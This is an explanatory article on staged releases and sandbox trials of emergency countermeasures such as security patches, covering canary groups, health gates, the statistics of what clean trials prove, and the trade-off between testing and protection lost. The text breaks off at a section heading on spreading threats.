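# Staged release and sandbox trials of emergency countermeasures

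## What staged releases and sandbox trials of countermeasures are

In a staged release, an organisation gives a change to a small part of a population first, watches for problems, and extends the change to the rest in steps if it finds none. A sandbox trial comes earlier, when engineers try the change in an isolated copy of the system, where a failure hurts nobody. Software companies use both methods for ordinary updates. The methods are harder to apply to a countermeasure, which is a change meant to stop or limit an attack or other threat. Countermeasures include security patches, filter rules that block malicious traffic, updates to the patterns antivirus software uses to recognise attacks, safeguards on AI models, and vaccines.

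Countermeasures can themselves do harm. If the maker sends one to everybody at once and it has a serious fault, everybody gets the fault at once. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows machines around the world. Sending a countermeasure out slowly, however, leaves most systems open to an attack already under way. The protection lost is the extra damage the threat does because some systems are still waiting for the countermeasure.

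Organisations have argued for decades over whether to deploy patches quickly or test them more first. NIST, the US standards institute, explains in its *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* that faster deployment gives attackers less time but raises the risk of disruption. More testing does the opposite, but it takes up staff time and can still miss problems. NIST repeated the point in nearly the same words in August 2025, when it revised its catalogue of security controls to deal with software updates. It leans towards speed, arguing that many organisations see disruption from patching as self-inflicted and a break-in as inflicted by someone else, although they can largely control the disruption and can hardly control the break-in. That argument holds for an organisation that patches its own machines on its own timetable, but it is weaker for the customers of a vendor that pushes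 an update to all of them within minutes.

### One emergency release, step by step

Suppose a security vendor has its software on 1,000,000 machines and learns that attackers are breaking into them with a malformed network request. Its engineers write a filter rule to recognise and drop such requests.

*How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026) divides patching into triage, development, testing, review by partners such as mobile carriers, delivery, and activation, which often requires a restart. Silvanovich works at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws and reports them to the companies responsible. In her experience, vendors can speed up triage and development once they know a problem is urgent, so for most of them the time a patch takes then depends mainly on testing and delivery.

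The engineers first load the rule into a sandbox replica, an isolated copy of the system where they can try a change without touching the real one. They check whether the rule stops the attack and whether the machine still does its job. *Design for a Changing Landscape*, a chapter by Kaczorowski, Lunney and colleagues on how Google makes security changes, suggests attacking the patched system with a working exploit. It warns that the system may still be vulnerable even if the exploit fails, because the patch may block only one method in a class of attacks. Whether the machine still does its job is harder to settle in a replica. *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the FBI and the Australian Cyber Security Centre, recommends testing in an environment that closely mirrors those of typical customers and deliberately trying to make the deployment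 process fail. Even a good replica differs from the real system, because artificial traffic can exercise most of the code but poorly reproduces the caches, cookies and other state that build up in real use.

The next stage is shadow mode, in which the new safeguard runs on real inputs and the system records its decisions without acting on them. The vendor can then check whether any of the requests that the safeguard would have dropped were legitimate. Kaczorowski and colleagues recommend such a dry run before enforcement because it turns up users and systems that the engineers had wrongly thought to be in scope. For a patch that alters the program itself, Google's engineers use a similar method called traffic teeing. They copy live traffic to a second system running the new version, compare the two sets of responses and discard the copies. Shadow mode provides no protection while it runs,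 and it cannot reveal harms that arise only when the safeguard acts, such as a customer's program crashing because a request it relied on never arrived.

At some point, real machines have to receive the rule. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's workbook on running large online services, defines canarying as a "partial and time-limited deployment" of a change, together with the evaluation used to decide whether the release continues. The name comes from the birds that miners took underground to detect poisonous gas. Engineers watch the canary group, the small part of the population that receives the change first. The control group is a comparable part that has not received the change and serves as the baseline.

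Google's worked example shows why the baseline matters. A release that fails 20% of requests receives 5% of the traffic. The error rate across the whole service rises by only one percentage point, which an operator may not be able to tell from ordinary noise, but the fault is obvious once engineers separate the figures by version. Comparing the same machines before and after the change is a poor substitute, because weekdays differ from weekends regardless of the software. A control group is not always a clean baseline either. The two groups often share databases and networks, so a bad release can harm both. Google therefore advises checking absolute limits as well as the difference between the groups.

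A health gate is a rule that lets a release widen, halts it or reverses it according to measured signals. At Google, engineers pause and roll back a release, or call in a person to investigate, when the canary group's error rate differs too much from the control group's. The threshold is difficult to set because a loose one lets bad releases through, while a strict one raises false alarms that operators may learn to ignore. In an emergency, a false alarm also delays protection for everyone still waiting. CISA and its partners want thresholds for acceptable error rates written down before anything goes wrong. They also want an automatic breaker or an equivalent of an emergency stop button.

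If the gate is satisfied, the vendor widens the release. A stage is one step of a staged release, defined by the share it covers and the time the vendor holds it there; engineers also speak of rings or waves. Coverage is the share of the population that has received the countermeasure at a given time. Soak time is how long the vendor observes a stage before widening. The trade press gives the plain reason for bothering: an instructor in IT Brew's *How to handle a patch-heavy Patch Tuesday* would rather learn of a broken patch on 50 machines than on 5,000. For the filter rule the vendor adopts this schedule, in which each figure includes the machines of the earlier stages:

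| Time since release | Machines covered | Coverage | Soak time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 to 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 hour |
| Hour 1 to 4 | 10,000 | 1% | 3 hours |
| Hour 4 to 12 | 100,000 | 10% | 8 hours |
| From hour 12 | 1,000,000 | 100% | none |

The sequence fairly closely matches the phases in the guide by CISA and its partners. Those phases are planning, development and testing, an internal rollout among the maker's own staff, a canary deployment to a limited number of customers, and a controlled rollout to the rest, with feedback used in the next plan. The guide does not set a speed for urgent fixes, so each organisation is to choose one based on its own and its customers' tolerance for risk.

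If a stage goes badly, the last resort is rollback, which returns systems to their state before the change. Rolling back a countermeasure also restores the vulnerability it addressed. *Design for Recovery*, a chapter by Joyner, McCune and colleagues in the same Google book as the chapter on security changes, considers two extreme policies. Allowing any rollback lets attackers restore an old flaw, while allowing none leaves the owner stuck with a bad update until engineers can build a newer version. One compromise is a list of versions to which no machine may return. Sometimes rollback is impossible. A vaccine can't be removed from a person once given, and Silvanovich describes the worst case for an update as one that "bricks" a device, so that it no longer works and can't receive the correction.

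### How an emergency differs from a routine release

The most visible difference between routine and emergency releases is how long they take. For large routine rollouts, NIST suggests a first round of technically knowledgeable users that lasts a few days, then a round of volunteers from across the organisation that lasts a few weeks. In an emergency, it keeps the canary group but cuts its soak time to between a few minutes and a few hours, which is long enough to confirm that the file is intact and the software still starts. The remaining machines follow over hours or days. Kaczorowski and colleagues also want even an accelerated patch to go out gradually, over hours or days.

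Routine schedules are getting shorter. Help Net Security's *Microsoft is rewriting Windows patch guidance because of AI* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Microsoft advised organisations to defer its monthly security updates by fewer than three days, on the ground that AI helps attackers find and exploit flaws sooner. A month earlier, CISA (2026) issued a directive ordering US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws rapidly and allowing them to defer the others. The limit for certain flaws is three days, according to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*; an earlier directive gave agencies two weeks for flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. The deadline covers the whole period from learning of a flaw to fixing it, so all stages and soak times must fit within it.

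In a routine release, the harm from waiting another hour is roughly constant and usually small. In an emergency there is also an attacker, so the harm depends on what that person does next and can change partway through the release. Joyner and colleagues give the example of a company that is calmly patching a flaw it found itself when the flaw becomes public and attackers start to use it. The company then has reason to release the patch much faster. They recommend designing the ordinary release system to run as fast as anyone might ever need, then limiting its speed by policy. In an emergency, staff raise the limits on a system they already use every week. Many organisations instead keep a separate emergency bypass, often called "break glass", that lets staff skip some or all stages when speed seems to matter more. Staff get little practice with a separate route, so they first discover its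 faults when they need it.

An organisation can vary the order of a release as well as its speed. In April 2014 Google had early access to the fix for Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read the memory of secure web servers, and its teams quietly patched a few key internet-facing systems before the public announcement. During the Shellshock emergency that September, they validated the patch on their production servers and then released it much faster than usual, without the long phases. Covering the most exposed systems first reduces the protection lost to delay, but it is in tension with the purpose of a canary group, since the most exposed systems are often also the ones whose failure would do the most harm.

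Google suggests setting the size and length of a canary trial from the record of earlier ones, but an emergency fix of an unfamiliar kind has no such record. One solution is to test countermeasures before an emergency. Silvanovich recommends feature flags, switches in the program that a remote server can set, because engineers can test each setting in advance and sending a new value takes very little data. Apple used one in 2019 to turn off group calls in FaceTime after a flaw let callers eavesdrop. When a flag turns a feature off, users go without it or fall back to an alternative until the patch is ready. NIST calls such measures emergency mitigation and wants organisations to have several prepared.

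Attackers may also be able to work out the flaw by comparing the new version with the old, a risk that CISA and its partners mention in their advice on patching. In SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook*, a practitioner recounts how a team did this in May 2026 with a critical fix for Drupal, a widely used program for managing websites. Using Claude Code, an AI coding tool, the team had a working attack 51 minutes after the patch appeared. A person had to step in once when the tool got stuck, and the writer estimates that an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days. This is a single case, and Drupal's public source code makes the comparison easier than it would be for a rule that never leaves the vendor's own servers. Still, where outsiders can obtain the update, attackers can start building an attack during the first stage, before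 machines in the later stages are protected. In the vendor's schedule, the first stage is still under way after 51 minutes, with coverage at 0.1%.

### Which harms a trial can detect

Trials are best at catching harm that is immediate and common. If a filter rule breaks one request in five, operators will see the failures within minutes on a thousand machines, and probably earlier in the sandbox replica. Trials miss other kinds of harm for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

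A canary group may be too small to reveal a rare harm. A rule that would crash a few dozen machines in a million could run on the first 1,000 without a failure. If the crashes depend on something unusual about the affected machines, the vendor needs to try the rule on more machines, because watching the same 1,000 for longer will not help.

A trial can be too short to catch a delayed harm, which appears only after the soak time has ended. Suppose the rule leaks a little memory with each request, and a machine takes two days to run out of memory. When the first machine fails, the whole population has had the rule for a day and a half. Google advises that a canary trial last at least as long as one unit of the system's work, which is a few seconds for a web request and far longer for a video-encoding job. A dormant defect is harder to catch. It is an installed fault that does nothing until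 a later input or change triggers it, so a trial of any length will miss it if the trigger does not occur.

A countermeasure may harm only one kind of system. Machines differ in operating system, hardware brand, firmware version and settings, network speed and location, and CISA and its partners warn manufacturers to account for this variety rather than just the number of devices. A canary group of volunteers or IT staff can be large and still contain none of the old servers on which a patch fails. Kaczorowski and colleagues describe two schools of thought on whether to start with the easiest cases, which builds support for the change, or the hardest, which exposes the most faults. There is a strong argument for including hard cases early in an emergency, since nobody needs persuading that the change is necessary, although a failure there may also do the most damage.

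Other faults appear only at full scale. Performance defects typically need heavy load, so a canary trial at four in the morning may pass a rule that will overload the same machines at noon. A central database that easily handles one extra query from each of a thousand machines may fail when a million machines each send one. Silvanovich notes that updating many users at once can also strain the systems that distribute the patch. A small trial group can't reproduce these conditions, though engineers can simulate some of them with artificial load.

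Finally, adversaries can provoke harm. Attackers who study the filter rule may find a variant of the request that gets past it, or craft traffic that makes it block a customer's legitimate users. In the sandbox, this happens only if the engineers try it themselves, and the 1,000 canary machines may attract no attackers in their single hour. NIST also recognizes that the patch itself may be compromised. Whoever tampered with it would then have good reason to keep it harmless until it had reached everyone.

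## What a clean trial proves about rare and delayed harms

A trial is clean if the canary group shows no detectable harm during the soak time. Engineers can use a clean result to calculate an upper limit on how common a harm may still be among the machines waiting for the countermeasure. That limit is often higher than people expect, and it holds only under assumptions that large fleets tend to violate.

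### The rule of three

Suppose the vendor's filter rule would crash a fraction p of all machines, and every machine in the canary group has this same chance of crashing, independently of the others. One machine survives with probability 1 − p, so all n machines survive with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were high, a clean trial would be very unlikely. The usual convention is to reject any value of p for which a clean trial would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains satisfies

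(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, means that if no harm occurs in n independent cases, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n.

After a clean first stage of 1,000 machines, the rule could still crash up to 0.3% of the vendor's million machines, or about 3,000. A clean group of 10,000 lowers that limit to about 300 machines, and a clean group of 100,000 lowers it to about 30. These are upper limits, and the true number may well be zero.

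The same formula gives the trial's power, the chance that the canary group reveals a harm of a given size. A harm that strikes 1 machine in 10,000 would crash 100 machines across the fleet, but a group of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing any of them.

| Rate of harm | Machines harmed in the million | Chance of a case among 1,000 | Among 10,000 | Among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
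| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a release crashes 1 in 10,000 machines, the vendor needs a canary group of 30,000 for a 95% chance of at least one crash. Somebody also has to notice the crash, and a single one among 30,000 machines looks like ordinary bad luck. If the health gate halts the release only at the third crash, the group has to hold about 63,000 machines for the same chance of stopping it. The same arithmetic applies to vaccine trials, and some side effects are too rare for any trial of practical size to find.

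### Harms that appear late

The rule of three treats a machine that has not crashed yet as one that never will. To allow for delay, let F(T) be the share of all eventual harms that appear within a soak time T. The number of cases that engineers can expect to see is then

n × p × F(T)

and the chance of seeing at least one is about 1 − e^(−n × p × F(T)).

Suppose a vendor tests a countermeasure on 10,000 machines for 12 hours, and it eventually causes 1 in 1,000 machines to fail. About ten of the test machines will fail at some point. Suppose also that the time to failure is exponential with a mean of 30 days, so an affected machine that is still working has the same chance of failing in each hour. Only 1.65% of the failures will come in the first 12 hours, so the expected number of cases is 0.165 and the chance of seeing any is about 15%. If the failures were immediate, the same trial would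 almost certainly detect them. To raise the chance to 95%, the vendor could watch the 10,000 machines for nearly 11 days, leaving machines outside the trial open to attack in the meantime, or watch about 181,000 machines for 12 hours.

When harm is delayed, the upper bound becomes 3/(n × F(T)). A clean result from this trial is therefore compatible with about 18,000 harmed machines in the million, compared with 300 under the simple rule of three.

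In the vendor's own schedule, the release opens to everyone at hour 12. By then, the first 1,000 machines have run the rule for 12 hours, the next 9,000 for 11 hours and the remaining 90,000 for 8 hours. With the same 30-day onset, these 100,000 machines provide about as much evidence as 1,150 machines observed until every harm had appeared. The bound is then about 2,600 harmed machines in the million, whereas a vendor that ignored how long each machine had run the rule would report 30.

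Under exponential onset, extra machines can substitute for extra hours early in a trial, because doubling either roughly doubles the expected number of cases. This doesn't work when the harm needs a minimum time to develop. For the slow memory leak described earlier, F(T) stays at zero for two days, so a larger canary group does not help during that time. Engineers rarely know the shape of F(T) for a new kind of countermeasure, but they can calculate the bound for several plausible delays to see which harms the trial had no real chance of detecting.

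### What breaks the simple bound

Machines also crash for reasons unrelated to the rule. If about 20 machines in a group of 10,000 would crash during the trial anyway, a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 adds ten crashes to the canary group. But chance alone will produce a gap of more than ten between the canary group and an equally large control group about one time in 18. A health gate strict enough to keep false alarms at 5% would miss the harm in about half of all trials. If the vendor uses a larger control group, made up of all the machines still waiting for the rule, the chance of catching the harm rises to about two thirds.

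In *Automating chaos experiments in production*, Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019) describe the same difficulty at the video service Netflix. Their platform makes one component fail for 1% of users, to test whether the rest of the service copes, and compares them with a control group of another 1%. They warn that errors are much rarer than successful plays, so error counts are much more likely to differ between the groups by chance. The groups of servers can also be very small. In their example, a 1% copy of a 180-server cluster has two servers.

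The derivation multiplies the machines' survival chances, which is correct only if the machines fail independently. Suppose a company sets up its computers in batches of 100 from one master copy, and the rule crashes either a whole batch or none of it. Then 10,000 machines amount to 100 independent cases, and the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.03%.

Even a slight suspicion of such dependence can greatly weaken the evidence from a clean trial. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study successive runs of one program instead of machines in a fleet. In their model, runs are positively correlated if a failure makes another failure more likely on the next run. After 100,000 clean runs, an assessor who is sure that the runs are independent can state with 99% confidence that the program fails no more than about once in 21,000 runs. If the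 assessor assigns a 0.35% probability to positive correlation, the bound rises to one failure in ten runs. This is a worst-case calculation for a program that the assessor does not expect to be perfect. It shows that 100,000 clean runs cannot by themselves rule out such a high failure rate, not that typical programs fail that often.

Salako and Zhao also find that, for such a program, more clean runs can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence. A very long clean record could also mean that the inputs were all easy or that the system for detecting failures is broken. A few early failures make both explanations less likely, so they can leave the assessor more confident in the end. A vendor could apply this by planting a known fault on some canary machines and checking that the health gate reacts. Netflix's platform injects faults for a different purpose, but the method would be much the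 same.

**Unrepresentative groups.** The bound applies only to the population from which engineers drew the canary group at random. If 2,000 of the million machines run an old version of the operating system and the rule crashes all of them, a random group of 1,000 contains two such machines on average and has about a 13% chance of containing none. To bound the crash rate among old machines, the rule of three must use the number of old machines in the trial, and two are too few for a useful bound. Even a random stage of 100,000 holds only about 200 old machines, so a clean result bounds their crash rate at 1.5%. If the vendor wants the 0.3% bound for each of 50 machine types, it needs 1,000 machines of each type, or 50,000 in total. Mirage, a research system for testing upgrades, chooses its canary groups by machine type for this kind of reason.

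The simple bound also assumes that a machine's risk does not change when its neighbours receive the countermeasure. If a shared database fails only once 300,000 machines are querying it, a clean stage of 100,000 puts an upper bound on the rate of harm at 10% coverage but not at full coverage.

**Records without enough detail.** A filter rule can fail by blocking a legitimate request or by letting an attack through, and a log that records only "error" doesn't show which happened. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study this problem in software that decides when a self-driving car should intervene, for example by braking. They conclude that records without the type of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. They also point out that an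 intervention changes what happens next. If the car brakes and nothing goes wrong, the braking may have been unnecessary. A filter rule that drops a request creates the same uncertainty, since nobody learns what the request would have done. Shadow mode avoids this because the request goes through.

### Checking the results continuously

It is a mistake to check the results of ordinary statistical tests constantly, as operators want to do during an emergency. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if the operator uses it once, at a time chosen in advance. Each further check of the growing data gives random variation another chance to cross the threshold.

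A sequential test avoids the problem by setting a threshold that limits the false alarm rate across all looks at the data. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, built one for canary trials at Netflix, where they had seen developers repeatedly apply tests meant for a single use. They simulated 100 pairs of data streams with no underlying difference and tested each pair after every new observation, up to 5,000 per stream. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Mann–Whitney tests, two standard ways to compare samples, raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 pairs, while the sequential test raised none.

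The method puts an uncertainty band around the distribution of a measurement in the canary group and another around the distribution in the control group. It raises an alarm as soon as the bands separate at any point. Comparing whole distributions matters because an average can hide harm. At Netflix, a longer wait before a video starts hardly affects a customer with a fast connection, but it may drive away one whose waits were already long, and a release can lengthen the longest waits without changing the mean. The bands have to be wider than those of a test checked only once, so that they remain valid every time the operator looks at the data. By Lindon and colleagues' formulas, a 95% band is about twice as wide after 1,000 observations, so the operator needs roughly four times as much data for the same precision.

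In one canary trial of a real release, the test detected longer waits about 65 seconds after the start. In another, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in successful plays after 11 seconds. The company's existing method, with its fixed schedule, would have taken 30 minutes or longer. This is a large gain for an emergency countermeasure, because operators can halt a bad release during the first stage without causing more false alarms that delay good ones.

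The gain applies to common harms on busy systems. Netflix receives a constant stream of plays, but a rarely used device produces data slowly, so the test takes longer. Comparing whole distributions works poorly for very rare harms. A fault that affects one observation in 10,000 can shift the distribution by at most 0.01 percentage points, and a single-use test with such bands would need nearly 900 million observations in each group to detect it, according to the formula. A direct count of crashes would need far fewer. Sequential testing also cannot detect a harm that has not happened yet. Lindon and colleagues do provide a second stopping rule, which ends a trial once the difference between the groups is almost certainly smaller than a tolerance the developer chooses. In an emergency, the developer would have to consider the attack as well as the fault when choosing that tolerance.

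### Estimating defects that nobody has seen

The rule of three applies when a trial finds nothing. Often a trial finds several small defects, and the vendor wants to know how many users would meet one that is still undiscovered. I. J. Good published an estimate for this kind of problem in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If the trial produces n reports, and s defects appear in exactly one report each, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will concern a new defect is s/n. Defects reported only once suggest that others about as rare have not been reported yet.

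*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes s/n, the number of defects reported exactly once divided by the total number of reports, as a guide to when software is ready for release. The method requires no assumption about how many defects exist or how common each one is. Suppose 400 of 10,000 canary machines send one report each, and eight defects appear only once. The estimated chance that the next report describes a new defect is 8/400, or 2%. Most machines report nothing, so the vendor should multiply this by the 4% that sent a report to get the share of machines affected, which is 0.08%, or about 800 in a million.

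Their argument for calling s/n an upper bound is that it attributes every defect seen once to the pool of unseen ones, although some are fairly common defects that happened to appear a single time. The estimate is therefore too high on average, but it can easily be too low in a given trial. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects, they compared s/n with the true chance of meeting an unseen defect:

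| Reports in the sample | Average of s/n | Average true chance | Samples in which s/n was at least the true chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

With 25 reports, s/n fell below the true value in almost half the samples. A vendor that needs a guarantee has to add a margin for sampling error, and Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point to published formulas for that margin. s/n is also zero whenever no defect has appeared exactly once, so a trial with no defects gives an estimate of zero risk, whereas the rule of three would still give 3/n.

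The data have to come from automatic crash reporting or something similar. Public bug databases are unsuitable because people file most defects only once, no matter how many users meet them. A sandbox replica fed with machine-generated inputs is also unsuitable for this purpose. Researchers already use s/n to decide when to stop such testing, but the result applies to the generator's inputs, which may have little in common with what customers send. The estimate also leaves out severity, since a cosmetic glitch counts as much as a crash at sign-in. Each estimate applies only to the software in its current state. Once engineers repair a defect that had blocked access to a feature, users can reach any defects behind it, and the vendor needs a new count.

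### Adding what engineers already believe

A vendor's engineers usually know something about a rule before its trial, because they have reviewed the code, run it in a replica and perhaps released similar rules. Bayesian inference combines such prior beliefs with the new evidence. The standard method requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify that much detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs and calculates the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them and with the trial.

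Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, use this method to decide how quickly to expand a fleet of self-driving vehicles. In the simplest version, the assessor gives only the probability that the system has no relevant fault. If that probability is 92%, a period of any length without a mishap supports 95% confidence that none will occur during five times as much further operation.

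The worst case behind this figure is a moderately common fault, because a very common one would probably have appeared in the trial and a very rare one would probably stay hidden afterwards too. The worst-case fault has about a 69% chance of staying hidden through the trial and an 84% chance of causing a mishap in the next period. The assessor started with an 8% belief in some fault. After the clean trial, that belief falls to about 5.7%, and multiplying it by 84% gives a risk of just under 5%.

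The table gives the prior belief in a fault-free system that an assessor needs for different claims.

| Further operation, as a multiple of the clean period | For 90% confidence | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

For modest extensions, a clean trial can add a good deal of confidence. An assessor who is 67% sure beforehand can be 90% sure after the trial of getting through a second period of the same length. For a hundredfold extension, the assessor needs nearly all the confidence before the trial begins.

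A staged release can repeat the calculation at every step. The vendor starts at a small scale and uses each clean result to justify a somewhat larger one. Bishop and colleagues call this confidence bootstrapping. They measure operation in total hours or miles across the fleet, so a growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. In one example, five vehicles run without a mishap for 24 months. When the factory then adds ten vehicles a month, the period for which the owner can have 95% confidence drops to ten months, then grows again as clean operation accumulates. If the factory adds only three a month for the first year, the period never falls below 15.4 months. For a fleet that grows at a constant rate from the start, the factor of five in operation becomes a factor of about 1.45 in calendar time.

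The security vendor's fleet grows far more abruptly. By hour 12 its canary machines have completed 831,000 machine-hours. With a 92% prior belief, the vendor could be 95% confident of another 4.2 million clean machine-hours, which a million machines would complete in a little over four hours. That covers the most urgent part of the emergency, and each clean hour extends the period covered, but it offers little reassurance about a fault that takes weeks to appear.

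The result depends heavily on the prior. Bishop and colleagues mention two expensively developed systems that did badly. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. They consider belief in a fault-free system reasonable only for very simple software. A short filter rule may qualify, but 92% seems high for a complicated patch that engineers wrote overnight. The method also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes after the trial, so a summer trial without mishaps proves little about driving in winter. A single mishap invalidates the argument, because it relies on the possibility that no fault exists.

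### Credit for evidence from another setting

Running a countermeasure in a sandbox replica is inexpensive and barely delays anyone's protection, so engineers would like to count the hours it runs there as evidence about real machines. In practice, they tend to either count all of this evidence or ignore it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) develops an intermediate position, again using conservative Bayesian inference.

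Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven safely in a city during autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios in either season. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, partly because 9% of summer scenarios involve adverse conditions, compared with 14% in winter. The assessor wants to show that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, and with no winter record, the assessor can be 84.4% confident of this. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises the figure to about 89.9%. They calculate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones in this example.

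More winter driving brings less and less benefit. The total gain levels off at a value that depends on the assessor's beliefs about the two seasons, so even a million winter scenarios would not make up for doubt about whether winter results apply to summer.

A vendor should not apply the eight-to-one figure to its replica. The car moved from a harder setting to an easier one, so the assessor could believe that the new setting was no worse. A countermeasure usually moves the other way, from a tidy replica to customers' messier machines. Without good reason to believe that the real machines are no harder on the rule than the replica was, the trial counts for little or nothing under this method. It could count for more if engineers made the replica harsher than reality, with heavier load and stranger configurations than customers are likely to have.

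### The limit on proving very high reliability

None of these methods can show that a rate of harm is extremely low from a trial of practical size. Littlewood and Strigini made the general argument in 1993 for software in critical systems, and Bishop and colleagues restate it. Some reliability requirements are so strict that a system could fail to meet them and still pass any feasible amount of testing. To be confident about far more operation than they have observed, people must rely mostly on what they knew beforehand.

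Civil aviation is the standard example. Regulators in the United States and Europe require the probability of a catastrophic failure to be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 300 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft. Showing with the same confidence that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than the average American driver takes 275 million miles without a death. Strong prior beliefs about the car's safety reduce the distance, but not enough to make it practical. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than the average driver would still need 69 million miles.

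The security vendor faces the same limit even with a much less demanding goal. Suppose the filter rule would crash only one machine in the million, perhaps one that controls equipment in a hospital. The chance that a randomly chosen canary group includes that machine equals the group's share of the fleet. For a 95% chance of finding the crash, the group would have to contain 950,000 machines, leaving only 50,000 for the trial to protect.

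Regulators have responded to the limit in different ways. Western aviation authorities accept evidence that developers followed demanding engineering practices, rather than requiring statistical proof that software meets the one-in-a-billion target. Britain's nuclear regulator expects both evidence of excellent production and independent checks, including statistical testing. Such testing is feasible partly because the individual systems it assesses do not usually need such extreme reliability. Each is one of several different layers of protection in the plant, so the failure of one need not cause an accident.

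## Models of the protection lost during a rollout

A vendor can weigh a faulty countermeasure against a slow release by estimating how many machines it would lose to each.

### Counting unprotected machine-hours

Let a(t) be the attack rate, meaning the chance that attackers compromise an uncovered machine during hour t, and let U(t) be the number of machines still uncovered in that hour. The protection lost is the sum over all the hours of the release:

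protection lost = Σ a(t) × U(t)

In the security vendor's schedule, 999,000 machines are unprotected for the first hour, 990,000 for the next three hours and 900,000 for the eight after that, a total of about 11.2 million machine-hours. If the attack rate is a constant 0.1% per hour, attackers compromise roughly 11,000 machines that an immediate release would have protected. Almost two thirds of the machine-hours come from the eight-hour stage, so the vendor would gain far more by shortening that stage than the first.

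The sum slightly overstates the damage because it can count the same machine as compromised twice, but at 0.1% per hour the error is below 1%. The sum should include only attacks the countermeasure would have stopped. If the filter rule blocks 80% of attacks, the protection lost is about 8,900 machines.

### The break-even attack rate

Suppose the rule has a 2% chance of containing a fault that disables every machine running it. Releasing it to everyone at once would disable 20,000 machines on average. If the first stage always reveals the fault, a staged release loses at most 1,000 machines to it, or 20 on average. Staging is better as long as attackers compromise fewer than 19,980 machines during the wait. Dividing that number by the unprotected machine-hours gives a break-even attack rate of about 0.18% per hour. At 0.1% per hour, a staged release loses nearly 9,000 fewer machines on average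 than an immediate one.

This calculation treats an outage and a compromise as equally bad, assumes that the fault appears immediately, and ignores the time engineers need to repair the rule. In the table, one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Break-even attack rate per hour |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.18% |
| A compromise costs ten times as much as an outage | 0.018% |
| An outage costs ten times as much as a compromise | 2% |
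| The fault appears after six hours | 0.16% |
| The fault appears after more than 12 hours | None, because staging loses at any rate |
| Repair takes 24 hours | 0.17% |

The harm from a faulty patch relative to that from a break-in matters a great deal, and it varies between customers. If the vendor can end an outage with a remote rollback, a customer may lose an hour's work, whereas stolen data can't be taken back. But a patch that permanently disables hospital equipment could do more harm than most break-ins.

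The fault's timing has little effect before hour 12, because at most 100,000 machines have the rule by then. After hour 12 every machine has it, so a fault that appears later, like the slow memory leak described earlier, causes the same outage in a staged release as in an immediate one. The staged release also loses protection during the rollout.

Repair time has less effect on the protection lost than on the cost of the outage itself. Almost the whole fleet is unprotected while engineers correct a faulty rule, but this happens only 2% of the time, so a full day of repairs adds only about 480,000 expected unprotected machine-hours.

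The result is very different for a rare fault. If the 2% chance were of a fault that disables one machine in 1,000, an immediate release would lose 20 machines on average. At an attack rate of 0.1% per hour, the vendor would accept 11,000 compromises by waiting, to prevent at most 20 outages on average. A small canary group is also likely to miss such a fault, as the rule of three implies. Rare faults therefore seldom justify a long wait unless each case is extremely serious.

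The vendor can apply the same reasoning to each stage. Suppose a stage lasts T hours and leaves U machines uncovered. Waiting costs a × T × U machines. If the stage has a probability p of revealing a fault that would have disabled the whole fleet, it saves p × U machines on average. The U cancels, so the stage is worth its time only if

p > a × T

At an attack rate of 0.1% per hour, the eight-hour stage is worthwhile only if it has at least a 0.8% chance of revealing a fleet-wide fault that the earlier stages missed. In the example it has no chance of doing so, because the first stage always catches the fault. The later stages make sense only because real vendors can't be sure of this. A vendor that was sure could open the release to everyone after an hour and lose about 1,000 machines to attackers instead of 11,000. It would still do better than with an immediate release at attack rates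 up to 2% per hour.

### Threats that spread

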